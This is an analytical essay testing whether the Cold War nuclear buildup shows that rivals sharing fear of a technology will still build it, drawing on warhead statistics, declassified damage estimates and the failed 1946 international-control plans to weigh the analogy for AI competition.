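# Nuclear deterrence as a precedent for building dangerous technology that rivals know to be dangerous

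## The argument from nuclear history and the facts behind it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to rely on it during the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991). Each held enough weapons to destroy the other and had reason to know that a war between them could end in its own destruction, yet both kept building more. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the number of nuclear warheads ever made at more than 125,000. The United States made 53 percent of them, and the Soviet Union and Russia made 44 percent.

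That record now serves as a precedent in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The worry is sharpest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The superpowers built nuclear weapons despite sharing a fear at least as vivid. This is the obvious objection to the hope that rival powers will hold back once they share the worry about AI.

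Shared risk perception means that each rival believes the technology could cause a catastrophe for both. Common knowledge is a stronger condition, in which each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Restraint means that a state chooses not to do something it could do with a technology.

### The argument in five steps

1. Both superpowers recognised that nuclear war could be a catastrophe for both.
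2. Both built nuclear weapons anyway, in the tens of thousands.
3. So shared risk perception is not enough to produce restraint.
4. Advanced AI is like nuclear weapons in the relevant respects.
5. So shared fear of AI will not stop rivals from building it.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from documents and speeches that show what scientists told leaders in Washington and Moscow, when the leaders understood it, and whether each side could see that the other had understood. If leaders on one side grasped the danger only after they had committed themselves to the bomb, the early years would be a poor test of the effects of shared fear.

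Warhead counts establish the fact in premise 2, but they do not show why governments built the weapons. Plans for international control failed in the 1940s, each government feared the other's lead, and strategists came to see the weapons as a means of preventing war. These explanations have different implications. If governments built the weapons because they expected them to keep the peace, then fear of nuclear war was one of the reasons for building. That would count against the hopeful view more than a finding that fear had no effect.

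Step 3 follows from the first two premises and needs only one case. The nuclear buildup is a counterexample to the claim that shared fear always produces restraint, but it concerns only the building of weapons. The superpowers also accepted limits on testing, worked against the spread of nuclear weapons and never used one on each other, and the history of those decisions is relevant to how broadly step 3 applies.

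Premise 4 depends on how nuclear weapons and AI compare in who builds them, what a state gains by building them first, and whether a rival can check that the other side has stopped. It also depends on whether the United States and China, today's leading rivals in AI, see the same danger in it. If they do not, the conclusion may be true but describe a situation that has not yet arisen.

Step 5 does not follow from step 3 alone. Something that is "not enough" by itself may be enough in combination with something else. A match is not enough to light wet wood, for example, but matches still play a part in starting fires. Step 5 needs a further premise, that whatever was missing in the nuclear case will be missing for AI too. Game theory, which sets out what each rival gains by holding back or racing, helps to identify what was missing.

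### Bombs, warheads and what carries them

An atomic, or fission, bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission explosion to trigger the fusion of hydrogen nuclei, and can release far more energy. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons.

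The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 yielded about 15 kilotons. That bomb and the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later killed some 200,000 people, according to HumanProgress' *Nuclear arsenals dwindle*. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in 1949. By 1953 both it and the United States had thermonuclear bombs, which Vaynman and Williams (2005) describe as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons. That factor fits the largest hydrogen bombs, but many thermonuclear warheads are much less powerful. Still, a single aircraft could now carry enough explosive power to destroy a very large city.

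A warhead is the explosive device itself. To be of military use, it needs a delivery system, which can be a bomber, a land-based missile or a submarine-launched missile. The United States deploys all three, which strategists call the triad. Our World in Data's *Estimated nuclear warheads deliverable in first strike* (2026) defines strategic warheads as those meant for targets away from the battlefield, such as military bases, arms industries and infrastructure. Non-strategic, or tactical, warheads are for use on or near the battlefield. A count of warheads is therefore a poor guide to how many could reach an enemy's cities on a given day.

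### How many warheads there were

Any count of warheads must either include or exclude retired ones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) defines the stockpile as active warheads, which are ready for use or could soon be, and inactive ones, which are kept at a depot with some components removed. A retired warhead no longer functions and is not counted in the stockpile, though it remains largely intact until technicians dismantle it. Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington, can mislead because the country figures leave out retired warheads while the world total includes them, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026).

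No single series is equally authoritative for every year. The US figures for 1967 and 1986 are official, but the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* supplies five of the years below. The Soviet and world figures for 1967 come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a reprint of an older series by Norris and Kristensen. The latest count comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, an FAS tally by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who have since updated it to the start of 2026.

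| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | World | Retired warheads counted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Not stated | Atomic Archive |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,632 | Not stated | Atomic Archive |
| 1967 (US peak) | 31,255 | 8,339 | 39,903 | US no; others not stated | U.S. Department of Energy; CNDP India |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 47,642 | US no; others not stated | Atomic Archive |
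| 1986 (world peak) | 23,317 | 40,159 | 64,449 | US no; others probably not | U.S. Department of Energy; HumanProgress |
| 1986, with retired | – | – | about 70,300 | Yes | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 30,114 | US no; others not stated | Atomic Archive |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 16,387 | US no; others not stated | Atomic Archive |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 | No | Kristensen and colleagues |
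| 2026, with retired | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 | Yes | Kristensen and colleagues |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The older series lists 3,057 US warheads for 1955 and 45,000 Soviet warheads for 1986, while the table lists 2,422 and 40,159. Neither difference affects premise 2. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same world totals for January 2026 as the FAS, but the same researchers lead both counts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

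*The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997) estimates that the United States led the Soviet Union in numbers of nuclear weapons by six to ten years, and that the peak rate of growth was about 5,000 weapons a year. Kristensen and colleagues stress that the vast majority of the later reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Leaders had already feared nuclear war for decades by then, but the rivalry had changed. The timing doesn't prove a cause, but it suggests that the end of hostility did more to shrink the arsenals than fear alone had done. Military stockpiles have lately begun to grow again. Kristensen and Korda's count of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

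### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is political scientists' standard account of how two states that both want safety can end up in an arms race. What one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Suppose one government builds bombers because it fears an attack. The government next door can count the bombers but cannot see the motive, so it prudently assumes the worst and builds missiles. The first government takes the missiles as proof that its fears were sound and orders more bombers. Both governments are now in more danger than when they started, although neither wanted a war.

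The account assumes that both sides mainly want security. If one side wants to dominate the other, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake. Historians of the Cold War have argued for decades over which description fits the Soviet Union and how the United States looked from Moscow. The difference matters a great deal for the argument about AI, because rivals caught in a security dilemma might escape it if each could show the other that it had stopped building, whereas a state bent on dominance would treat the same arrangement as a chance to get ahead.

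Warhead numbers fit the security dilemma only loosely. In 1967 the United States had nearly four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Over the next two decades the US stockpile shrank by a quarter while the Soviet one grew almost fivefold. If each side had been matching the other's total, the two stockpiles would have changed in more similar ways. Warhead counts are a crude measure, since warheads differ greatly in power and the total explosive power of the US arsenal had been falling since the mid-1960s. Still, mutual fear alone does not explain why the US stockpile shrank while the Soviet one grew.

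### Five kinds of restraint

The word "anyway" in premise 2 covers only one of five acts that a state can decline to take with a dangerous technology, and the nuclear record varies considerably across them.

- **Building.** A state forgoes making weapons that it could make. Here the superpowers did worst, as the table shows.
- **Testing.** A state forgoes the trial explosions that reveal whether a design works. Giving up tests hampers new designs much more than it hampers production, because a factory can go on turning out a proven warhead.
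- **Deploying.** A state keeps weapons in storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,012 of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads were deployed in January 2026. India and Pakistan are thought to keep nearly all of theirs in storage.
- **Spreading.** States that have the weapons withhold them from others, and states that could acquire them decline to. Eight decades after Hiroshima nine states have nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its own, and McNiesh (2013), in *The History of Global Nuclear Stockpiles*, records that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to return to Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.
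- **Using.** A state that has the weapons does not fire them. The United States is the only country to have used them in war, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The United States’ Nuclear Inventory* (2020) notes, and it did so twice, in August 1945.

States have built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two in war. This record fits poorly with the claim that fear is powerless, because so few were used, and with the claim that fear is powerful, because so many were built. People who cite the nuclear case as a precedent for racing usually have the building of weapons in mind, while those who cite it as a reason for hope usually have their use or spread in mind, so the two can disagree at length without disputing any facts. Success with one kind of restraint also doesn't make up for failure with another, since a state that never fires its weapons still runs the risk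 of accident and miscalculation for as long as it has them.

### How common the analogy is, and what one case can show

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language works that explicitly draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to derive lessons for governing AI. She found them by searching academic databases and the web, and sorted them into four areas: the early development and control of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She calls the analogy "particularly prevalent and influential", but her review does not measure its prevalence because she included only works that use it.

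Her categories do not include the five-step argument. Most of the works she describes use nuclear history for practical purposes, such as finding a model for an inspection agency or a warning in a plan that failed. She mainly finds that much of this history remains useful despite the differences between the two technologies. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals respectable, since governments once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely.

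Premise 4 of the five-step argument does require it, so the differences that Hatz collects weaken this argument more than they weaken the literature she reviews. Scholars tend to agree that the competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium. Several of the works find no consensus on the risks of AI comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

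Hatz also lists limits on any reasoning from historical precedent. History offers no direct counterfactuals, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in one of the works she reviews, and complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice. Nobody can rerun the Cold War with less fearful leaders to see whether they would have built 200,000 warheads or fought a nuclear war over Berlin. The actual warhead totals are consistent with fear having limited the buildup or prevented a war. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the early proposals for international control, add that there is only one such case and that the surviving record of it may be biased.

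Step 3 still holds despite these limits, because one exception is enough to refute a claim about what always happens. But the limits weaken step 5, which uses a single rivalry to predict how different governments will treat a different technology.

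## What both sides knew about the danger

The argument from nuclear history begins with the premise that both superpowers recognised that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both. Documents from Washington and Moscow support this from about the mid-1950s, but much less well for the 1940s, when each government committed itself to building the bomb.

"Both knew" can mean three things. With private knowledge, each government knows of the danger. With mutual knowledge, each also knows that the other knows. With reliance, each can count on the other to act on what it knows. Private knowledge came first, mutual knowledge followed within a few years, and reliance came late and was only partial.

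### The scientists' warnings of 1945

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, described the danger before anyone had tested a bomb. In *The Franck Report*, a secret paper of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) rejected three ways the United States might hope to stay safe. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The United States could not monopolise the world's uranium. A larger stock of bombs would not protect it either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first and without warning. The physicists expected the arms race to be under way in earnest by "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon.

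The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The first estimate was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The second was far too short when measured by warhead counts, because the United States still had more warheads in 1975.

Franck and his colleagues also predicted that the Russian government would share the fear of nuclear attack. Russia had the space to disperse its industry, but it too would "shudder" at the sudden loss of Moscow and Leningrad. They concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal.

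In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist on the committee, followed with a petition to President Truman signed by 70 project scientists. It asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms, and it warned that American cities, like those of other nations, would live in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. Truman apparently never saw it. The Interim Committee, which advised him on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

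Truman had heard of the danger from his own Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who told him in April 1945 that the new weapon might lead to the complete destruction of modern civilisation. So American leaders had the warning in outline before Hiroshima. But the programme was three years old by then, and the Franck Report gives fear of a German bomb as the main motive for it. The decision to build the first bomb is therefore weak evidence of how governments act on a danger they share with a rival.

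### Castle Bravo and the scale of the danger

In July 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the two powers were like two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other, but only at the risk of its own life. He added that the twenty-thousandth American bomb would do little to offset the two-thousandth Soviet one. This was a forecast, since the Soviet Union had only about 200 warheads even in 1955. ICAAD's *Estimate of the Effects of Nuclear Attack on This Country*, a secret American study, used 1959, an admittedly arbitrary choice, as the year in which the Soviet Union would reach "nuclear plenty".

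On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had treated the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel as nearly inert, but under neutron bombardment it produced extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily.

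The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive dust on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Some of the boat's catch had already gone to market in Japan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, the police had a thousand tons of other fish destroyed because contaminated fish had got mixed in, and prices halved overnight.

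Fallout drifts with the wind and can kill people far from any target, in countries that have no part in the war. A government that considers only blast and heat, which have a limited range, can think of a nuclear war as the loss of a certain number of cities. After the Castle Bravo test, newspaper readers everywhere knew about the danger of fallout. The test also showed that the people who understood the weapon best could be wrong about its power by a factor of two and a half.

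### Malenkov's speech and his retreat

Soviet leaders had said little of the kind while Stalin lived. In 1946 he declared that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, although in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build one. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), interprets the public scorn as a refusal to look intimidated. On this reading, the danger Stalin saw in the bomb was that the Americans would use their monopoly to extract concessions.

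Georgy Malenkov, who became premier when Stalin died, broke with that line on 12 March 1954. Time's *The Cold War* quotes him as saying that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization", and adds that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only capitalism. The speech came eleven days after Castle Bravo but before the *Lucky Dragon* reached port on 14 March, so the alarm over the boat cannot have prompted it.

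Later that month Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues who had built the bombs drafted a memorandum on the effects of thermonuclear war, in response to President Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations in December 1953. As Holloway recounts, they gave a rough estimate that a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe, and wrote that stockpiles would be large enough to do it within a few years. The minister in charge of the programme sent the draft on 1 April to Malenkov, to the party leader Nikita Khrushchev and to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, but the government never published it. Malenkov had already given his speech by then, so the draft could not have been its source, although the scientists may well have told him the same thing in person.

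Malenkov retreated within weeks. In late April he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that a new war would bring down the capitalist system. At a meeting of the party's Central Committee on 31 January 1955, Molotov still called Malenkov's earlier talk of destroyed civilisation "a very dangerous theoretical error", and Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken it for official policy, according to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). The Committee removed Malenkov as premier, and its decree condemned his statement as likely to breed "inaction" and to help imperialists who were counting on "atomic blackmail". Khrushchev read the decree to party members of the Supreme Soviet on 8 February and told them that a war would end in victory and the end of capitalism, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting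 of the Party group* (1955).

Nobody in these exchanges disputed the physics. Malenkov's accusers complained that his words would demoralise communists and encourage their enemies. They had received Kurchatov's memorandum ten months earlier. Khrushchev later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that he had learned the facts about nuclear weapons in September 1953 and could not sleep for several days. This recollection is flattering to him, but if it is even roughly right, he knew about the danger he was denying.

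The same decree also blamed Malenkov for bad harvests, for favouring light industry and for his closeness to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom the leadership had executed in 1953, so nobody can say how much the one sentence about civilisation contributed to his fall. The episode is poor evidence that Moscow was ignorant of the danger and better evidence that a Soviet leader could not safely admit to it in public.

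### The secret estimates for Eisenhower and Kennedy

A small group under the National Security Council, the US president's main forum on defence, prepared detailed yearly studies of the damage a war with the Soviet Union would cause. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries. A 1954 forerunner, which counted only industrial areas, put American deaths at 9.6 million at most. Estimates soon rose much higher.

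| Report | War imagined in | American dead | Dead on the other side | Judgement on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 to 85 million | – | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Greater Soviet losses, war not settled |
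| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China | Partly still secret |
| 1963 | – | – | – | No advantage to either side, even if the United States struck first |

These numbers come from war games with invented Soviet plans, and the staff knew it. According to minutes in the ICAAD archive, the group's director warned at the briefing on the 1957 report that any estimate three years ahead was speculative. His staff had just told the Council that the survival of the United States would be in doubt under every attack they had studied.

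The presidents seem to have taken the estimates seriously. According to the historian Ira Chernus in *The Ironies Of Apocalypse Management*, Eisenhower told the Council in August 1956 that nobody could defeat communism by war because the destruction would leave both sides paralysed, and that he found the problem "virtually unsolvable". After the 1958 briefing he objected to planning for the "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union because there was a limit to what human beings could endure. Kennedy heard his first briefing in July 1961. He said "And we call ourselves the human race" to his Secretary of State, perhaps as he left it.

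### When each side knew that the other knew

American leaders privately understood the danger in outline in 1945 and in detail by the mid-1950s. Soviet leaders privately understood it by the spring of 1954 at the latest.

The evidence that each side knew the other understood the danger is in public statements. In January 1953 Truman told Congress that nuclear war was not a possible policy for rational men. He addressed part of the speech directly to Stalin, remarking that Lenin, who had predicted war between the two systems, was a "pre-atomic man". Eisenhower also spoke publicly about the danger, at the United Nations that December, and Kurchatov's memorandum shows that Soviet officials studied his speech closely. Soviet signals to the Americans were less clear. Americans could read Malenkov's sentence in *Time*, but they could also see him retract it and then lose his job. The two leaderships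 met at Geneva in July 1955, in the first such summit in ten years. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wrote afterwards that each country there had learnt that none of the others wanted war, and had understood why. Mid-1955 is therefore a reasonable but approximate date for when the knowledge became mutual.

This shared knowledge did not lead the two sides to rely on each other. A few months after Geneva, Eisenhower said of the Soviet leaders, "You can't trust them when they are talking nice", and added that he could not trust them when they talked tough either. Chernus attributes this distrust to the president's fixed ideas, but there was also a sound reason for it. The American study of 1954 assumed that the Soviet Union would prefer to avoid nuclear war, yet it included a Soviet attack because Moscow might expect an American one and try to strike first. In the studies of 1962 and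 1963, the United States attacked for the same reason. A government that dreads nuclear war may still start one if it believes that the other side is about to, and knowing that its rival is equally afraid does not remove that worry. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two sides did come to rely on each other in a limited way, but much more to avoid war than to end the buildup.

Secrecy made it harder for either side to see how much the other knew. Forty-four people attended Kennedy's briefing in 1961, and after leaks to the press only eleven attended the next one, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*. The broad danger was already public by then. Around 1959 Time's *The Atom* printed official estimates that an attack would kill 6,098,000 people in the New York area and three-quarters of the population of Boston. But neither government could see how the other's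 leaders weighed such figures in private.

### Different dangers, different remedies

People who agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous often had different dangers in mind. Franck and Oppenheimer saw the arms race itself as the central problem and an agreement to stop it as the remedy. Kurchatov and Malenkov stressed that nuclear war would harm all humanity, making victory meaningless for either side.

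American planners worried most about a surprise attack. Their 1957 study recommended bombers on constant alert, hardened missile sites, fallout shelters and better warning systems. These measures made sense against a surprise attack, but some of them could make accidental war more likely. Bombers that can take off within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground, but launching them that quickly leaves less time to find out that a warning is false. Accidental war gets much less attention than surprise attack in the documents of the 1940s and 1950s. It became harder to ignore once missiles cut the flight time between the two countries to about half an hour.

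In 1955 Khrushchev and Molotov also worried that fear would make their own side give way. A leader with that worry has a reason to hide what he knows about the danger, and perhaps to build more weapons to avoid looking frightened. Agreeing that a technology is dangerous therefore does very little to settle policy until the parties also agree on which danger is most important.

### Whether officials thought they could win

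Many officials continued planning to fight and win a nuclear war, which suggests that the perception of danger was only partly shared. Three days after Malenkov's speech, the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, briefed officers from all the services on its war plan. A navy captain's account of the briefing (Moore, 1954) survives in *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours*, whose title refers to the Soviet Union. In January 1956 the National Security Council discussed how to stockpile strategic materials for a war, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). Such a stockpile would be useful only if enough factories survived to use it. The Center for Public Integrity notes that most of the secret damage studies predicted the United States would essentially "win". Common Dreams' *The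 Real Eisenhower* (2008), an opinion essay, goes further, presenting the president as someone who planned to win a nuclear war and said that "he would rather be atomized than communized".

This evidence is real, but much of it doesn't contradict the first premise. To "win" in the damage studies meant losing fewer people and less industry than the enemy. In the 1958 report, the United States came out ahead in a war that killed more than a quarter of its population, a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. Eisenhower's remark about being atomised suggests that he preferred ruin to surrender, but it is hardly a sign that he underestimated the ruin. The evidence would undermine the premise only if it showed that leaders expected their own country to survive more or less intact. Khrushchev's speech of February 1955 comes closest to expressing that expectation, but there are good reasons to doubt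 that he believed it.

The Soviet armed forces' view of the danger is harder to establish. They wrote of victory in nuclear war well into the 1970s, and in 1977 the historian Richard Pipes argued in a well-known essay that they meant it. But former Soviet officers gave a different account when John Hines and colleagues interviewed them after the Cold War for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). One general described a briefing in 1972 at which the General Staff told the leadership that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. He said that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was visibly shaken. When the exercise called for Brezhnev to press a button that launched missiles with dummy warheads, he asked more than once whether it was really only an exercise. A retired general's memory twenty years later is weaker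 evidence than archival records, but his story suggests that the leadership was not confident of victory.

How much of the nuclear buildup came after both sides understood the danger depends on the date chosen. If both leaderships had accepted by the Geneva summit of 1955 that a general war would ruin them, nearly all of it came afterwards. A sceptic could insist on 1963, when the American studies stopped finding any advantage. By then the American stockpile was close to its 1967 peak, so most of its growth had taken place while officials expected a war to ruin the United States but still leave it ahead of the Soviet Union. The American buildup is therefore a less clear test of how fear affects a buildup than people usually assume. The Soviet one is a clearer test, because the Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1975 and 1986, after Brezhnev's briefing.

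## Why the plans for international control failed

The Franck Report, written by scientists in June 1945, predicted that only mistrust, and not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal on nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic plants under an international body and eventually to give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union offered to ban the bomb outright. Neither accepted the other's plan. Mistrust was a large part of the reason, but the desire for agreement was also weaker than the report had assumed.

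In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these negotiations for lessons that governments might apply to AI and similar technologies. They relied mostly on the work of historians, who have written far more about the US government than about the Soviet government, so the paper's conclusions about Soviet motives are less certain.

### From Bohr's appeal to Stimson's covenant

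The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first proposal during the war. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of a postwar arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not say who would inspect what, what would happen to existing plants, or what order the steps would follow.

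Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for having discussed atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk. Britain and the United States refused to tell Moscow about the Manhattan Project, but Moscow got information anyway from informants including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the project's British team. The refusal probably showed Stalin that his allies were hiding something from him.

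Stimson, the Secretary of War, came round to the idea slowly. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as more liberal rule at home. By September 1945 he had stopped expecting such concessions and become more worried about the bomb. In a memorandum he presented to the Cabinet just before retiring, he proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the Western powers would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb.

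Stimson had proposed no way to check whether countries kept the covenant or to punish those that broke it, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb. In polls that September, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. The public also favored an agreement more than a means of enforcing one. In October, 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported control through the UN Security Council.

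In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed an order for the steps toward international control, which Bohr and Stimson had not done. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors while gradually exchanging information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the question. Byrnes had left key passages about the stages out of the American proposal. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. The order of steps was therefore causing trouble in Washington before the Soviet Union objected to it.

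### How the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme was to work

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They handed the work to a group of consultants. Robert Oppenheimer took the lead because he was the one who understood the physics. The consultants' report, finished in March, was the most detailed American plan of the period.

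The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If governments could own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to catch them secretly diverting material from legal plants, and the evidence would usually be disputable. The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous activities, meaning those with military applications, out of national hands. A UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material fit for bombs. It would also do research on weapons, partly so that its staff would recognise new dangers. National governments could still build power stations and laboratories, under licence and inspection.

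The Authority's ownership was meant to make cheating obvious. Because only the Authority could lawfully operate uranium mines and separation plants, any under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. A government that wanted bombs would have to build such a plant in secret or seize one of the Authority's. A seizure would be public from the first day, and other countries could respond while the government was still turning the plant's output into weapons. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

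This scheme could not have physically stopped a determined great power. It would have provided warning and left the response to others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperative security measures rather than immediate punishment, so the plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The plan also had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped that engineers could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes (forms of the same element), leaving a fuel that national power stations could use safely because it would run a reactor but not explode. The report admitted that a country with enough skill might reverse the process, and other scientists soon pointed out that the idea was impractical. Without denaturing, it was much harder to separate safe activities from dangerous ones, and the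 Authority would have had to own or watch far more.

The report was vague about how the United States would give up its bombs, the issue that would matter most in Moscow. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages once the Authority existed, but the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not say whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

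### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives liked, to present the American plan at the UN, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch did not want to be what he called a "messenger boy" for other people's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the new commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) describes the speech as the introduction of a revolutionary plan.

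He had altered the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme in four ways.

- **Punishment.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- **The veto.** The five permanent members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union among them, can each block its decisions. Baruch wanted to abolish that right in atomic matters, so that no great power could shield itself from punishment.
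- **The first step.** The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the American side at that point.
- **Private industry.** Companies would keep mining and refining, and the Authority would own or manage only activities it judged dangerous to world security.

Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, and several well-placed Americans thought he was wrong. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and no vote in the Security Council could prevent other countries from going to war. The critics had the stronger argument. But the veto had some value to Moscow, which faced a Security Council dominated by the United States and its friends. Moscow could not have used it to stop an American attack, though it could have used it to deny the attack UN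 approval. By the time the criticism reached Baruch, he had promoted his position so hard to the American public that he had little room to retreat.

The survey was the more serious change. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a hidden American veto because the United States could use it to learn what it wanted to know about the Soviet programme, then abandon the process after giving up very little.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

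Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June. He proposed a treaty under which countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy the ones they had within three months after it took effect. Breaking the treaty would be a "crime against humanity", but each country's own laws would set the penalties. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

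The American delegation could not accept the Soviet offer, because only the United States had bombs to destroy. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected it to accept, and think the offer was made for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had similar motives. It had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement, and kept negotiating largely so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, attacked Baruch's plan before the General Assembly and called Baruch "conceited".

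At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions ended the plan's chances because no scheme of control could work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto the plan in the Security Council.

The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their atomic programmes throughout the talks, and neither had offered to pause. The arms race therefore did not simply follow the failure of the talks, as the introduction to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, presents it.

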